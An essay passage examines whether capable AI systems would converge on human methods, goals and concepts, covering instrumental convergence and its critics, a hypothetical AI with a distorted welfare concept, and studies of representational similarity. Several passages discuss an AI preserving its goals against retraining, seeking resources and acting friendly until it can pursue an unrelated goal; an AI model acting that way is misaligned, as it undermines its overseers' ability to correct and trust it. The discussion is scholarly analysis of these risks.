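In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 60 turns. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, points out that this allows about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. No player, human or machine, could check them all. Anything that plays chess well has some way to ignore nearly all of these sequences, and anything that plans well outside chess, where there are even more possibilities, has some way to ignore nearly all of those.

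Dividing a planning problem into parts is a very effective way to reduce the search. Suppose a traveler will come to 20 junctions with 10 roads at each, which makes 10²⁰ routes. A computer that checked a million routes a second would need about three million years to check them all. If the traveler first picks four towns to pass through, splitting the journey into five legs of four junctions each, every leg has only 10,000 routes. The computer can check all 50,000 in a twentieth of a second. The reduction is the same whatever the traveler wants to do on arrival.

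Dividing a route this way can miss the best one, which may not pass through any of those towns. It also works badly when the parts affect one another, for example if the quickest first leg burns so much fuel that none is left for the last. And the arithmetic doesn't show which towns to pick, just as Minsky's argument for reusable parts didn't show which parts a learner should use. Capable planners should therefore converge on dividing problems, but they could divide the same problem in quite different places.

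A planner also has to decide how far to look ahead. Chess has roughly 27,000 sequences of three moves, but 729 million of six, so at some point the planner must stop and estimate how good its position is. Heylighen describes a very general method called hill-climbing, in which a planner takes whichever next step looks best and backs up when it reaches a dead end. Planners can differ greatly in how they make these estimates. A grandmaster and AlphaZero both look ahead, but the grandmaster considers few positions and judges them well, while AlphaZero considers far more than a person could.

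Spending time or other resources to get information makes sense for agents with very different goals. Suppose a driver wants to reach a town as soon as possible. The mountain road takes 2 hours if the pass is open, and 6 if it is closed and she has to turn back. The valley road always takes 4. If the pass is open on 70 percent of days, the mountain road takes 3.2 hours on average, so she should choose it if she can't find out more. If she phones first to check, she can take the mountain road when the pass is open and the valley road when it isn't, which averages 2.6 hours. The call saves her 36 minutes on average, so it is worth making if it takes less time than that, whatever her reason for the trip.

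Bostrom notes that in formal models of this kind information never has negative value, and that it has none if it couldn't change a decision. The models assume that the agent doesn't care about knowledge for its own sake and that other agents can't see into its mind. Learning and thinking can also use more resources than they are worth. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a rock, attaches permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

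These arguments are about as good as arguments about unknown minds can be, because they depend on limits that every physical agent has. But they support only broad similarities in method, and only among agents whose problems are hard enough to need planning.

### Trading in a circle

Capable agents might also converge on consistent preferences, since inconsistent ones can lose them money. Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a bag of cherries, and the cherries to an apple. It will pay one coin to exchange any of these for one it prefers. It starts with an apple and ten coins, and a trader makes it a series of offers.

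| Trade | The agent gives | The agent gets | Coins left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apple and one coin | Cherries | 9 |
| 2 | Cherries and one coin | Banana | 8 |
| 3 | Banana and one coin | Apple | 7 |

The agent liked each exchange, but it ends with the apple it started with and three fewer coins. Two more rounds would leave it with the apple and a single coin. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Bostrom mentions a similar trick for exploiting an agent with incoherent beliefs, in which a bookmaker offers it bets that each look favorable but together guarantee a loss.

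Writers on AI safety have used such cases to build a larger argument, which the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) examines in *There are no coherence theorems*. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy would certainly serve the agent better, as refusing every trade would have done here. As Thornley sets it out, the argument has two premises. First, theorems show that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximizing expected utility. Second, sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that we will be able to represent these agents as maximizing expected utility.

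Thornley replies that no such theorem exists. *There are no coherence theorems* goes through the results that people cite and describes what each of them establishes. The best known is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It shows that we can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
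- Transitivity: if it likes the first option at least as much as the second, and the second at least as much as the third, it likes the first at least as much as the third.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of some third outcome doesn't change which of them it prefers.
- Continuity: if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.

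The theorem isn't about losses, so to show that an agent which violates an axiom will lose out, someone has to construct a money pump for that axiom. The fruit trader violates transitivity, but Thornley's main objection concerns completeness.

### Preferences with gaps

Suppose a woman can't decide between a job as a surgeon in Leeds and a job as a cellist in Lisbon. The hospital offers her another thousand pounds a year, and she still can't decide. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra money would have made her prefer the surgeon's job. She neither prefers one job nor thinks them equally good, so her preferences are incomplete. Orthodox decision theory counts this as irrational. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013) argue in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that such preferences are very common in ordinary life and that the theory should allow for them.

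They seem to expose her to a money pump. She starts with the surgeon's job with the raise and trades it for the cellist's job, since she doesn't prefer either. She then trades the cellist's job for the surgeon's job without the raise, again because she doesn't prefer either. She is now worse off than when she started.

Thornley points out that she can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Having turned down the surgeon's job with the raise, she will refuse the same job without it and go to Lisbon. She never has to rank surgery against music. The same rule would even stop the fruit trader after its first trade. It gave up the apple for the cherries and likes a banana less than an apple, so it would refuse the banana.

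A critic might say that the rule fills the gaps in her preferences as she makes choices. After her first exchange, she behaves just like someone who prefers the cello to the ordinary surgeon's job, and a far-sighted agent might commit itself in advance to choices that fill every gap. But how the rule fills a gap depends on the order of the offers. Had she started with the cellist's job, she might have exchanged it for surgery and then refused a worse-paid cellist's job. So we couldn't predict her choices in one case from her choices in the other, as we could if she had a fixed ranking.

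Some pressure toward consistency remains. An agent that constantly trades against clever rivals will lose money if it trades in circles, so it has good reason to change its preferences or adopt a rule like Thornley's. An agent that rarely trades has much less reason. Bostrom makes this point about incoherent beliefs, which may do little harm if the agent doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker or refuses to bet. Making its beliefs coherent also takes effort that might be better used elsewhere.

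The pressure also doesn't determine what an agent will want. The fruit trader could become consistent by liking either apples or cherries best. If it enjoyed swapping, it might have been getting good value for its coins all along. Greater consistency wouldn't make an AI more like a person either, since people's preferences have gaps and are sometimes circular. An agent with a complete and perfectly consistent ranking of everything would be alien in that respect.

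### Goals that many goals would produce

According to Bostrom, Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that all advanced AI systems are likely to have "basic drives", or "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". These include surviving, improving oneself, acquiring resources and preserving one's own goals. Bostrom agrees with the underlying idea but dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people have a reason to file their tax returns even though they feel no urge to.

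Bostrom's own instrumental convergence thesis is that gaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. He gives five examples, all of which have exceptions.

| Instrumental goal | Why it would help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can go on working for its goal | A copy of the agent could do the work instead |
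| Unchanged final goals | An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later | Others would trust it only if it came to value keeping its word |
| Better reasoning | It leads to better decisions | Reliable experts are available, or learning costs too much |
| Better technology | It turns the same materials into more of what the agent wants | The technology costs more than it is worth |
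| More resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any goal | Rivals already hold them, or the agent can't gather them cheaply |

Bostrom thinks the argument that agents will seek resources is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals. If it could build one probe that copied itself, it could gather material from distant stars using few resources beyond those needed for the first launch. Even a modest goal might then lead it to keep gathering. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them, then use further resources to recount them in case it had made a mistake. Each recount would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would continue if recounting had no relevant downside and it had nothing better to do.

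The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin observes in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments of this form used to have more hopeful conclusions. John Rawls based his principles of justice partly on goods that a reasonable person would want whatever else they wanted. Immanuel Kant, on one common reading, argued that people have reason to help one another because anyone may need help to achieve their goals. That argument is about agents who depend on one another, and Bostrom's superintelligence without rivals might not depend on anyone.

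### An agent with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to the step from the first part of Bostrom's thesis to the second. A billion dollars would help Gallow do many things he wants to do, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because it would take too much of his time and he would probably fail. Whether an agent will pursue something depends on the drawbacks of pursuing it and on what else the agent could do. Some reply that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so the reply assumes knowledge of the agent's desires that nobody is supposed to have.

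He tests the thesis with a mathematical model of a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are random. A world is one complete way things could turn out, including what Sia does. Her utility function gives each world a number, which is independent of the numbers for other worlds. The expected number is the same for every world, and the actual number is equally likely to fall above or below it by any given amount. Sia always chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

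Gallow proves that, for any two acts, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. But when she has three or more acts to choose from, some can be more likely than others to be the one she most prefers. He finds three such tendencies.

Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act that leads to one world for certain has that world's number as its expected utility, which may be very high or very low. An act that could lead to either of two worlds with equal probability has the average of their numbers, which is usually less extreme. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best or the worst on the list. Gallow's result assumes that the numbers follow a bell curve. The effect may be small. In his example with three acts, Sia's probabilities of choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 percent.

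In many decisions she is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can keep them and later choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will certainly lead her to take the first prize. There are three possible outcomes: she keeps her desires and takes the first prize, keeps them and takes the second, or changes them and takes the first. Each is equally likely to be her favorite, and two of them involve keeping her desires, so she will keep them two times out of three.

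For a similar reason, Sia tends to favor acts that give her more choices later. Suppose a different prize is available on each of five days, and the game ends when she takes one. If she cares only about which prize she gets, she will take the first prize only if it is her favorite. The chance of that is one in five, so she will probably wait.

Gallow finds no general tendency toward survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources. Sia might even leave more to chance by improving her own mind, since she can't know what she will choose once she is smarter. Wanting more choices can also lead her to risk death. In another of Gallow's cases, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. If she picks a complete plan at the start and keeps to it, she is much more likely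 to begin by playing, because many more possible plans start that way.

### The missing bicycle

When Gallow posted a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?* online, readers raised a serious objection. One commenter said that its models contain no actions like the ones in dispute, which are valuable because they improve what the agent can do later. The commenter compared a plan to make a million small changes to the world with a plan to improve technology first and then make 999,999 larger ones. Sia is equally likely to prefer either complete plan, as Gallow's theorem shows. But nearly all the plans that are best for some desire or other could still begin with improving technology.

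For example, suppose Sia stands on a long road and has ten moves. On each move she can step left, step right or stay where she is. She can instead use her first move, and only that one, to fetch a bicycle, and then each remaining move takes her ten steps left, ten steps right or nowhere. She wants only to finish as close as possible to a particular spot, which is equally likely to be any of the 181 spots within ninety steps of where she starts. For 150 of those spots, every best plan begins with fetching the bicycle.

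Now suppose she has a separate random desire about every possible sequence of moves, as in Gallow's model. Every sequence is then equally likely to be her favorite. A quarter of them begin with the bicycle, so she will fetch it only a quarter of the time.

The two answers differ because Gallow assumes that the numbers for different worlds are independent. Other readers objected that an agent should value similar worlds similarly. This seems right for most of the goals in the debate. An agent that wants paperclips will value two worlds with the same number of them about equally, however it made them, and better tools will usually help it make more. Gallow replied that he aimed to prove things about every decision rather than about one model. He was not at all confident about what random desires would lead to in the commenter's example, since an early action that opens up more plans may also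 make the outcome less predictable.

Another commenter rejected talk of random goals, arguing that the only distribution of goals that isn't arbitrary is the one training produces. That objection counts equally against the usual argument for convergence and Gallow's argument against it. Gallow assumes random desires only for the sake of argument, and he grants that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than something else.

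### When more is no help

Sharadin bases his objection to the convergence thesis on goals like going four steps, for which a bicycle is useless. On the usual view, an agent has an instrumental reason to do something only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sharadin asks what "promotes" means. An obvious answer, that the action makes success more likely than doing nothing would, doesn't cover every case. Suppose a department rejects anyone who asks about a job, and will hire an applicant named Artie only if he does nothing. Doing nothing is the only thing that promotes his goal, but it doesn't meet this definition because it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does.

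Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only relative to a particular alternative. Gathering extreme amounts of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but an agent will seldom have only those two choices. Gathering extreme rather than moderate amounts would be dangerous, but it doesn't promote every goal. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like what the agent wants. On that view, if an agent wants to count the sand on a beach, owning a great deal doesn't in itself bring it any closer to that goal.

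Goals with no natural end are harder for him, because an agent that wanted more digits of pi could always use another computer. He replies that nobody has shown that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are like this. He adds that even if having vast resources would help such an agent, trying to get them might not, because the attempt is difficult and could fail disastrously.

The example of the 32 paperclips suggests a reply to the one about the gum. The shop might be closed, and a million dollars would pay for a taxi to another one. Such a small advantage would matter only if getting the money took almost no effort. The disagreement is therefore largely about how hard it is to gather and use resources, and Bostrom accepts that an agent without easy ways to do so may not bother. Sharadin's objection is strong against the claim that almost any goal would lead to limitless acquisition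 in a wide range of situations. It is much less reassuring about an agent that has an endless goal and easy means of pursuing it.

### Replies from 2025 and 2026

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Helena Ward and Jen Semler, 2025) raises a separate objection to Bostrom's argument about keeping goals unchanged. It argues that instrumental rationality requires an agent only to take suitable means to the goals it has, not to preserve those goals. If a woman gives up her goal of climbing a mountain and stops training, she is not neglecting a goal, because she no longer has it. The paper distinguishes instrumental rationality from choosing one's goals for good reasons, which is a different kind of rationality and not the kind the convergence thesis is about.

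This is convincing when a goal fades, but less so when the agent chooses in advance whether to lose it. Suppose someone offers the climber a pill on Monday that will remove her ambition by Tuesday. When she decides whether to take it, she still wants to reach the summit, and the pill would make that less likely. An AI deciding whether to accept retraining would be in the same position.

The broader debate has moved toward weaker versions of the thesis. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of the leading defenses supports a version strong enough to show that AI agents will seek power and disempower humanity in the process. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, replying to critics in 2025, write that the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation. They also point out that an agent could want power without wanting it enough to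 destroy its rivals, just as a state may seek power and still care at least a little about people in other states.

### Agents with many values

Heylighen argues that the convergence thesis depends on a false picture of intelligent agents, in which one goal determines everything they do. Animals have many separate tests for what to seek and avoid. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Different situations trigger different tests, and the tests often conflict. People eat without restraint when hungry and remember that they want to lose weight when they are less hungry. Heylighen thinks this inconsistency helps living things adapt and keeps them from taking any one aim to extremes.

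He believes that language models have absorbed a similar mixture of values from human writing. In his view, a model asked to design a paperclip factory would never suggest using people as raw material, because nothing it had learned would make that a plausible next step.

Heylighen also argues that an agent with a single overriding goal could never work out how to achieve it, because the planning would be too much for any possible computer. To remove every obstacle to making paperclips, the agent would have to consider termites, rust, sunspots, burrowing rodents and an endless list of other things. It would also have to consider how its solutions interact, since replacing wooden beams with metal ones prevents termite damage but makes rust a problem.

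The argument from computation rules out an agent that considers everything, but a single-minded agent doesn't have to. Chess programs have only one aim, and they beat grandmasters without checking 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips could likewise use rules of thumb, deal with the largest obstacles and ignore minor ones such as rodents.

Heylighen's point about many values is stronger, but it only weakens the thesis about instrumental goals. A person with dozens of conflicting aims still has good reason to stay alive, and money will help her with most of them, but she is less likely to sacrifice everything else for more of it. The attack on Hugging Face that Pachocki described suggests that learning from human writing does not guarantee that an AI will keep balancing its aims this way.

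None of this counts against shared methods. Heylighen's argument relies on them, because he holds that any intelligence in the real world must use rules of thumb, consider only a few steps at a time and ignore most of what it could think about. That would be true of an agent however many values it had.

### Same methods, different acts

Two lawyers from the same law school can use the same methods to prepare opposite sides of a case. Agents that share an instrumental goal may also act differently. To get more computing power, one AI might ask its owners, another might earn money and rent it, and another might break into someone else's servers. Bostrom warns that even when we can predict a superintelligence's instrumental goal, it might pursue that goal through a plan that would never occur to us, perhaps one that uses undiscovered physics.

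Agents with different goals may also act alike. A system that wants to cure malaria and one that wants to calculate more digits of pi could both make the same request for a faster computer, for equally sensible reasons. Both could also help people. Bostrom observes that promoting human welfare might be the best way for an agent to get what it needs for an unrelated goal. The pi system would then behave like a friendly one until it expected to calculate more digits some other way.

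## Whether AI systems share human concepts

An AI that helps people only to get more computing power to calculate pi has a final goal that nobody gave it. An AI whose final goal is human welfare could also go wrong, if its concept of welfare differs from ours. Concepts connect the claim about alien values to the claim about alien reasoning, because an agent's goals contain concepts and it also reasons with them. If its concepts are alien, a goal that people describe with a familiar word may be alien too.

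### The wrong concept of welfare

Suppose developers train an AI to improve people's welfare by rewarding it, in thousands of cases, for helping the sick, the hungry and the lonely. The human concept of welfare includes health, friendship, freedom and much else, but the AI learns a simpler concept, the share of a person's wants that she has satisfied. It then meets a patient who has satisfied six of her ten wants.

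| What the AI could do | Wants satisfied | Wants in all | Welfare by the AI's concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| Treat her illness | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Give her a drug that removes her four unsatisfied wants | 6 | 6 | 100% |

Treating her illness raises her welfare under both concepts. The same was true of everything the AI did for people in training, when it had no way to change what they wanted, so its developers would have seen a kind and competent assistant. Once it has the drug that changes what she wants, it will give it to her.

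The AI may have every fact right, including what the drug does and how horrified her family will be, so teaching it more pharmacology won't stop it. Its values now differ from people's, but the difference began with a concept that, like grue, matched the human one in every earlier case.

This concept isn't alien. Stoic philosophers advised people to give up wants they could not satisfy, and a person could hold something like the AI's view. Even a slightly wrong version of a familiar concept can therefore be dangerous. An alien concept would be harder to guard against, because developers who could not state it would not know which cases to test.

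An AI may have the ordinary human concept of welfare, use it to predict what people will say and do, and still pursue a goal that contains a different concept of welfare. Finding a human concept inside an AI therefore doesn't show that the AI's goals contain it.

### Natural abstractions

According to AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis, most of the world can be described by short summaries, many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same ones, and ordinary human concepts are among them. A liter of air, for example, contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and speed. Collisions soon scramble nearly all of that detail, but a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to predict how the air will affect a thermometer or a lung.

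This claim is stronger than the claim that capable minds will make the same predictions. Wentworth and David Lorell have proved a theorem about when minds that make the same predictions must also share a concept. For a jar of air that has settled, one agent might have a summary, A, that makes the left and right halves independent, so that anyone who knows A learns nothing more about the right half by examining the left. Another agent might have a summary, B, that it can work out from either half alone. The theorem is that A determines B.

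To prove this, suppose someone knew A but was still unsure of B. She could work out B from the left half and so learn something new about the right half, since B can be worked out from that half too. But knowing A was supposed to leave her nothing more to learn about the right half from the left. Any two agents whose summaries meet both conditions can therefore translate between their concepts. Temperature and density together come close to meeting them.

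The theorem doesn't show that such summaries exist in every case, or that a mind will form them. They clearly exist for air, but it is much harder to establish whether they exist for fairness or welfare.

In 2024, Wentworth traced much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to this hypothesis. He wrote that if he came to think it false, his picture of AI would be much like Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's reply was milder than item 33 of his list, where he wrote that an AI's thoughts are not built from our concepts. He would not be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions and what they make possible, and the least in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is reflective, because a textbook is easy only for a certain kind of reader. An AI that finds nothing difficult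 may have no such concept. Yudkowsky considers human values heavily reflective.

Wentworth agreed that an AI would not apply "easy to understand" to itself as people do. But he said it might need a concept of what humans find easy in order to predict them, and developers could use that concept without expecting the AI to care about it. He also wanted AI mainly for hard science and engineering, which need few reflective concepts. Yudkowsky guessed that they disagreed more about whether training can reliably aim an AI at any chosen goal. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed there, because he also didn't expect training to do so.

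Other participants in the exchange offered two arguments for overlap. One was that people act on their values and constantly talk about them, so a system that predicts people well will probably represent those values somewhere. The other was that an AI that shared no concepts with us could not learn from our books or equations and would have to rebuild science from nothing, which would take a long time. An AI that can use our physics can probably understand our values too.

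The second argument is convincing against the idea of a completely alien mind. Its last step is weaker, because the equations for an electron are the same for every reader, and Yudkowsky thinks human values are not. His position also implies that machine and human concepts should match well for physical things and progressively worse for actions, effort and value, which researchers could check.

### How to compare two networks

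When a network processes a photograph or a sentence, researchers record its internal activity as a long list of numbers, called the network's representation of the input. They compare two networks by checking which inputs have similar representations in each one. Comparing the lists number by number would be pointless, because the fifth number in one network's list has no connection with the fifth in the other's.

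One method compares which items two networks represent as similar. Researchers give 1,024 photographs to a vision network and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, they list the ten other photographs with the closest representations in the vision network. They then list the ten captions closest to its caption in the language model and count the items that appear on both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbor score is the average count divided by ten. Two unrelated networks would score about 10 ÷ 1,023, or 1 percent.

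Another method, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares everything at once. For each network, researchers make a table with one row and one column for every input, in which each cell records how similar the network's responses to two inputs are. After adjusting both tables so that their rows and columns average zero, they calculate:

CKA = sum of the products of matching cells ÷ (size of the first table × size of the second)

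The size of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared cells. The score is 1 if the tables are proportional, and close to 0 if they have little in common.

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues used comparisons like these to support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network is trained only on pictures and another only on text. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. The hypothesis treats photographs and sentences as shadows of the same world, and predicts that networks that learn enough from either will recover that world's structure. Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision networks.

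### What remains after recalibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why larger networks can seem more alike than they are. The first is width, which is how many numbers make up each representation. When representations are very wide, even random ones make each input look similar to itself and about equally unlike all the others, so any two networks' tables of similarities between inputs look alike. The CKA similarity score of two unrelated networks grows roughly in proportion to width divided by the number of inputs. The second is depth. Networks process an input in layers, and researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks allow more comparisons, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

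Their remedy is to measure luck directly. They shuffle the captions, so that the dog on the beach might go with a sentence about a tractor, and repeat the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles they set a threshold that chance seldom exceeds. They then rescale the real score:

calibrated score = (raw score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

With a threshold of 0.5, calibration turns a raw score of 0.6 into 0.2 and any score below the threshold into zero. When Gröger and colleagues tested this on random data, the raw scores rose with width and depth, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero.

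They then repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language model's capability. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose exactly in step.

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The whole table of similarities | 0.86 | 0.45 |
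| Procrustes distance | How well one set of representations can be rotated to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | Which items are closest to each item | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

More capable models were more alike in which items they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed those neighbors. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker hypothesis, named after Aristotle, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. They describe it as a refinement of Huh's hypothesis, since networks that matched completely would also have the same neighborhoods.

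Two replies appeared within the year. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbor score compares only nearby items and ignores distances, while CKA compares all items and depends on distances. To separate the two differences, the researchers connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, known as a minimum spanning tree, and counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also rose with capability after calibration, but the trend flattened as they required the lengths of the shared links to agree more closely. They conclude that networks converge on which things are related, near and far, and much less on exact distances.

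Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, doubt that the tree adds much. Every such tree links each item to its nearest neighbor, and these links made up about 88 percent of the shared links in the networks they studied, so the new measure mostly repeats the old one. They also question the calibration. Choosing the best of many layers raises the chance level by an amount that differs from model to model, and subtracting it can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its direction. They consider it an open question whether networks converge globally.

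Koepke and colleagues also challenged the result about neighbors. They found that the overlap collapses when researchers use many more items but still count only ten neighbors, and concluded that networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to scale. Among a thousand photographs, the ten closest to a spaniel may be other dogs, but among a million they may be spaniels on lawns, so networks must agree much more finely to pick the same ten. The score stayed nearly stable when the number of neighbors grew in proportion to the number of items.

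The best-supported finding is only that more capable networks are more alike in which things they represent as similar, at the coarse scale these tests use. A correlation of 0.85 shows just how steadily that similarity between networks rises with capability, so two networks could fit the trend and still differ on most neighbors.

### Comparisons with people

To compare machines with people, psychologists often show someone three objects, such as a hammer, a saw and a spoon, and ask which is the odd one out. With enough answers, they can work out which objects people group together, and researchers can give a model the same test. In 2025, Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million such judgments about 1,854 natural objects from language models, some of which could also process images. They found that 66 dimensions that people could interpret summarized the judgments well, and that objects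 clustered much as they do in human judgments. The dimensions also corresponded to patterns of activity in several regions of the human brain that respond to scenes, faces and bodies.

The same year, Florian Mahner and colleagues found less similarity to people in a network trained to recognize images. They derived dimensions for the network and for people in the same way. Visual properties dominated the network's dimensions, while meaning mattered much more in people's. Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to interpret until the researchers compared them directly with human ones, so a label that fits a handful of examples can be misleading.

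A network's training data also matters. Josephine Raugel and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one vision model that differed in size, amount of training and type of images, and compared them with recordings of human brain activity. All three factors affected the resemblance, and the largest models trained longest on the kind of photographs people take came closest. Gröger and colleagues note that the choice of measure can change which model appears most like a brain.

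This evidence makes it hard to maintain that today's models share no concepts with us. But it is strongest for physical objects such as hammers and spoons, where Yudkowsky expects agreement. People also chose, named and photographed these objects, and a study of this kind cannot detect a category if the test contains no examples of it. Similar experiments on effort, consent or welfare would test his view better, particularly if they included cases such as the drug, where the human concept and similar concepts lead to different judgments.

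### Concepts that people lack

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that a model represents and uses but that people cannot adequately relate to their own concepts.

Their most useful contribution is to distinguish finding a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might find a pattern of activity that recurs in many contexts, and show that a model plans further ahead when they strengthen it and less far ahead when they suppress it. They could label the pattern with a number and measure it precisely without knowing what it represents.

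Pierucci and colleagues also argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than people could describe. A distinction sorts a network's internal states into those that have some property and those that don't. Three on-off switches have 8 states, and there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to sort those states. Ten switches have 1,024 states and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them, a number with 309 digits. If the number of states is infinite, Cantor's theorem implies that the distinctions outnumber all finite descriptions. A real computer has finitely many states, so someone could in principle describe any distinction by listing the states on one side of it, but most of the lists would be too long to write out.

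The argument is valid, but it concerns possible distinctions and doesn't show that a model uses any that humans lack. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these distinctions are arbitrary divisions that no model tracks, and that which ones a trained model uses is an empirical question. As with possible minds, the vast number of possibilities doesn't show which ones training selects.

The argument applies equally to brains, which also have far more ways of sorting their states than anyone could describe, so it can't show that machines are stranger than we are. Its distinction between representations that have a finite description and those that don't is also the wrong one for the search that Pierucci and colleagues propose, because they count mathematics and computer code as finite descriptions. Any representation that researchers located and wrote down in coordinates would therefore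 have a finite description, whether or not anyone understood it.

The proposed search doesn't depend on the argument. It looks for structures that meet three conditions:

- Researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined set of contexts.
- Changing it has a specific effect on what the model computes or does, beyond the effect of a random change of the same size.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or unstable answers, although the structure itself is stable.

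Researchers would identify candidates on one set of data and test them on another, to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real findings. They would also study how each candidate relates to other representations, including which ones lie near it and which operations turn it into them.

The third condition is the weak one. Nobody could name the structure of DNA in 1900, but it later became an ordinary part of human knowledge. People may fail to interpret a representation because they lack time or good tools, or because it happens to mix familiar concepts. Even if the failure lasts, the explanation may just be too long to follow, as it is for the child in Edward's chess example, who has every concept in it. Grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas, so people may be able to acquire a concept that nobody has today.

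The examples in *Xeno-Interpretability* are all hypothetical. In one, a model treats love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem as the ends of a scale and systematically uses the points between them. In another, a representation makes distant words more likely to share a letter, which would be odd but easy to state. Pierucci and colleagues explain the lack of real cases by arguing that most methods start from a human concept, such as refusal or truthfulness, and search for it in the network, so they mainly find concepts that people already have. This is a good reason not to treat the lack of real cases as strong evidence against alien concepts, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

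### What a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) started from human vocabulary and identified the representations that a model is ready to express in words. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, they found the pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce it, either immediately or later. They averaged over a thousand texts so that the pattern would reflect a general readiness to use the word rather than its role in one sentence. They call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical tool it uses. The J-space is their name for the set of states that can be made by combining a few of these patterns.

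The contents of the J-space affect what the model does. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test in which the model completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the J-space, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed all of the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

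The J-space never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation in the model's activity. When the researchers suppressed it, the model still wrote fluently, and it classified the sentiment of texts and found facts in passages about as well as before, but it almost completely lost the ability to reason in several steps.

The other 90 percent is not necessarily alien, as one of the experiments by Gurnee and colleagues shows. They recorded the model's activity when someone asked it to talk about a familiar concept, subtracted its average activity for a hundred other concepts, and split what remained into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Typically about 93 percent lay outside. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the inside part of the item's representation with another item's put that other item among the model's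 five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, but replacing the outside part did so in only 5 percent. Most of what the model represents about an ordinary human concept is therefore in a form that it can't readily report.

Similarly, people keep their balance and parse sentences without being able to say how, and nobody regards those processes as alien. In another test, researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. When asked to name the language, the model answered French, but when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish, so it was also using the familiar distinction between the two languages outside the J-space.

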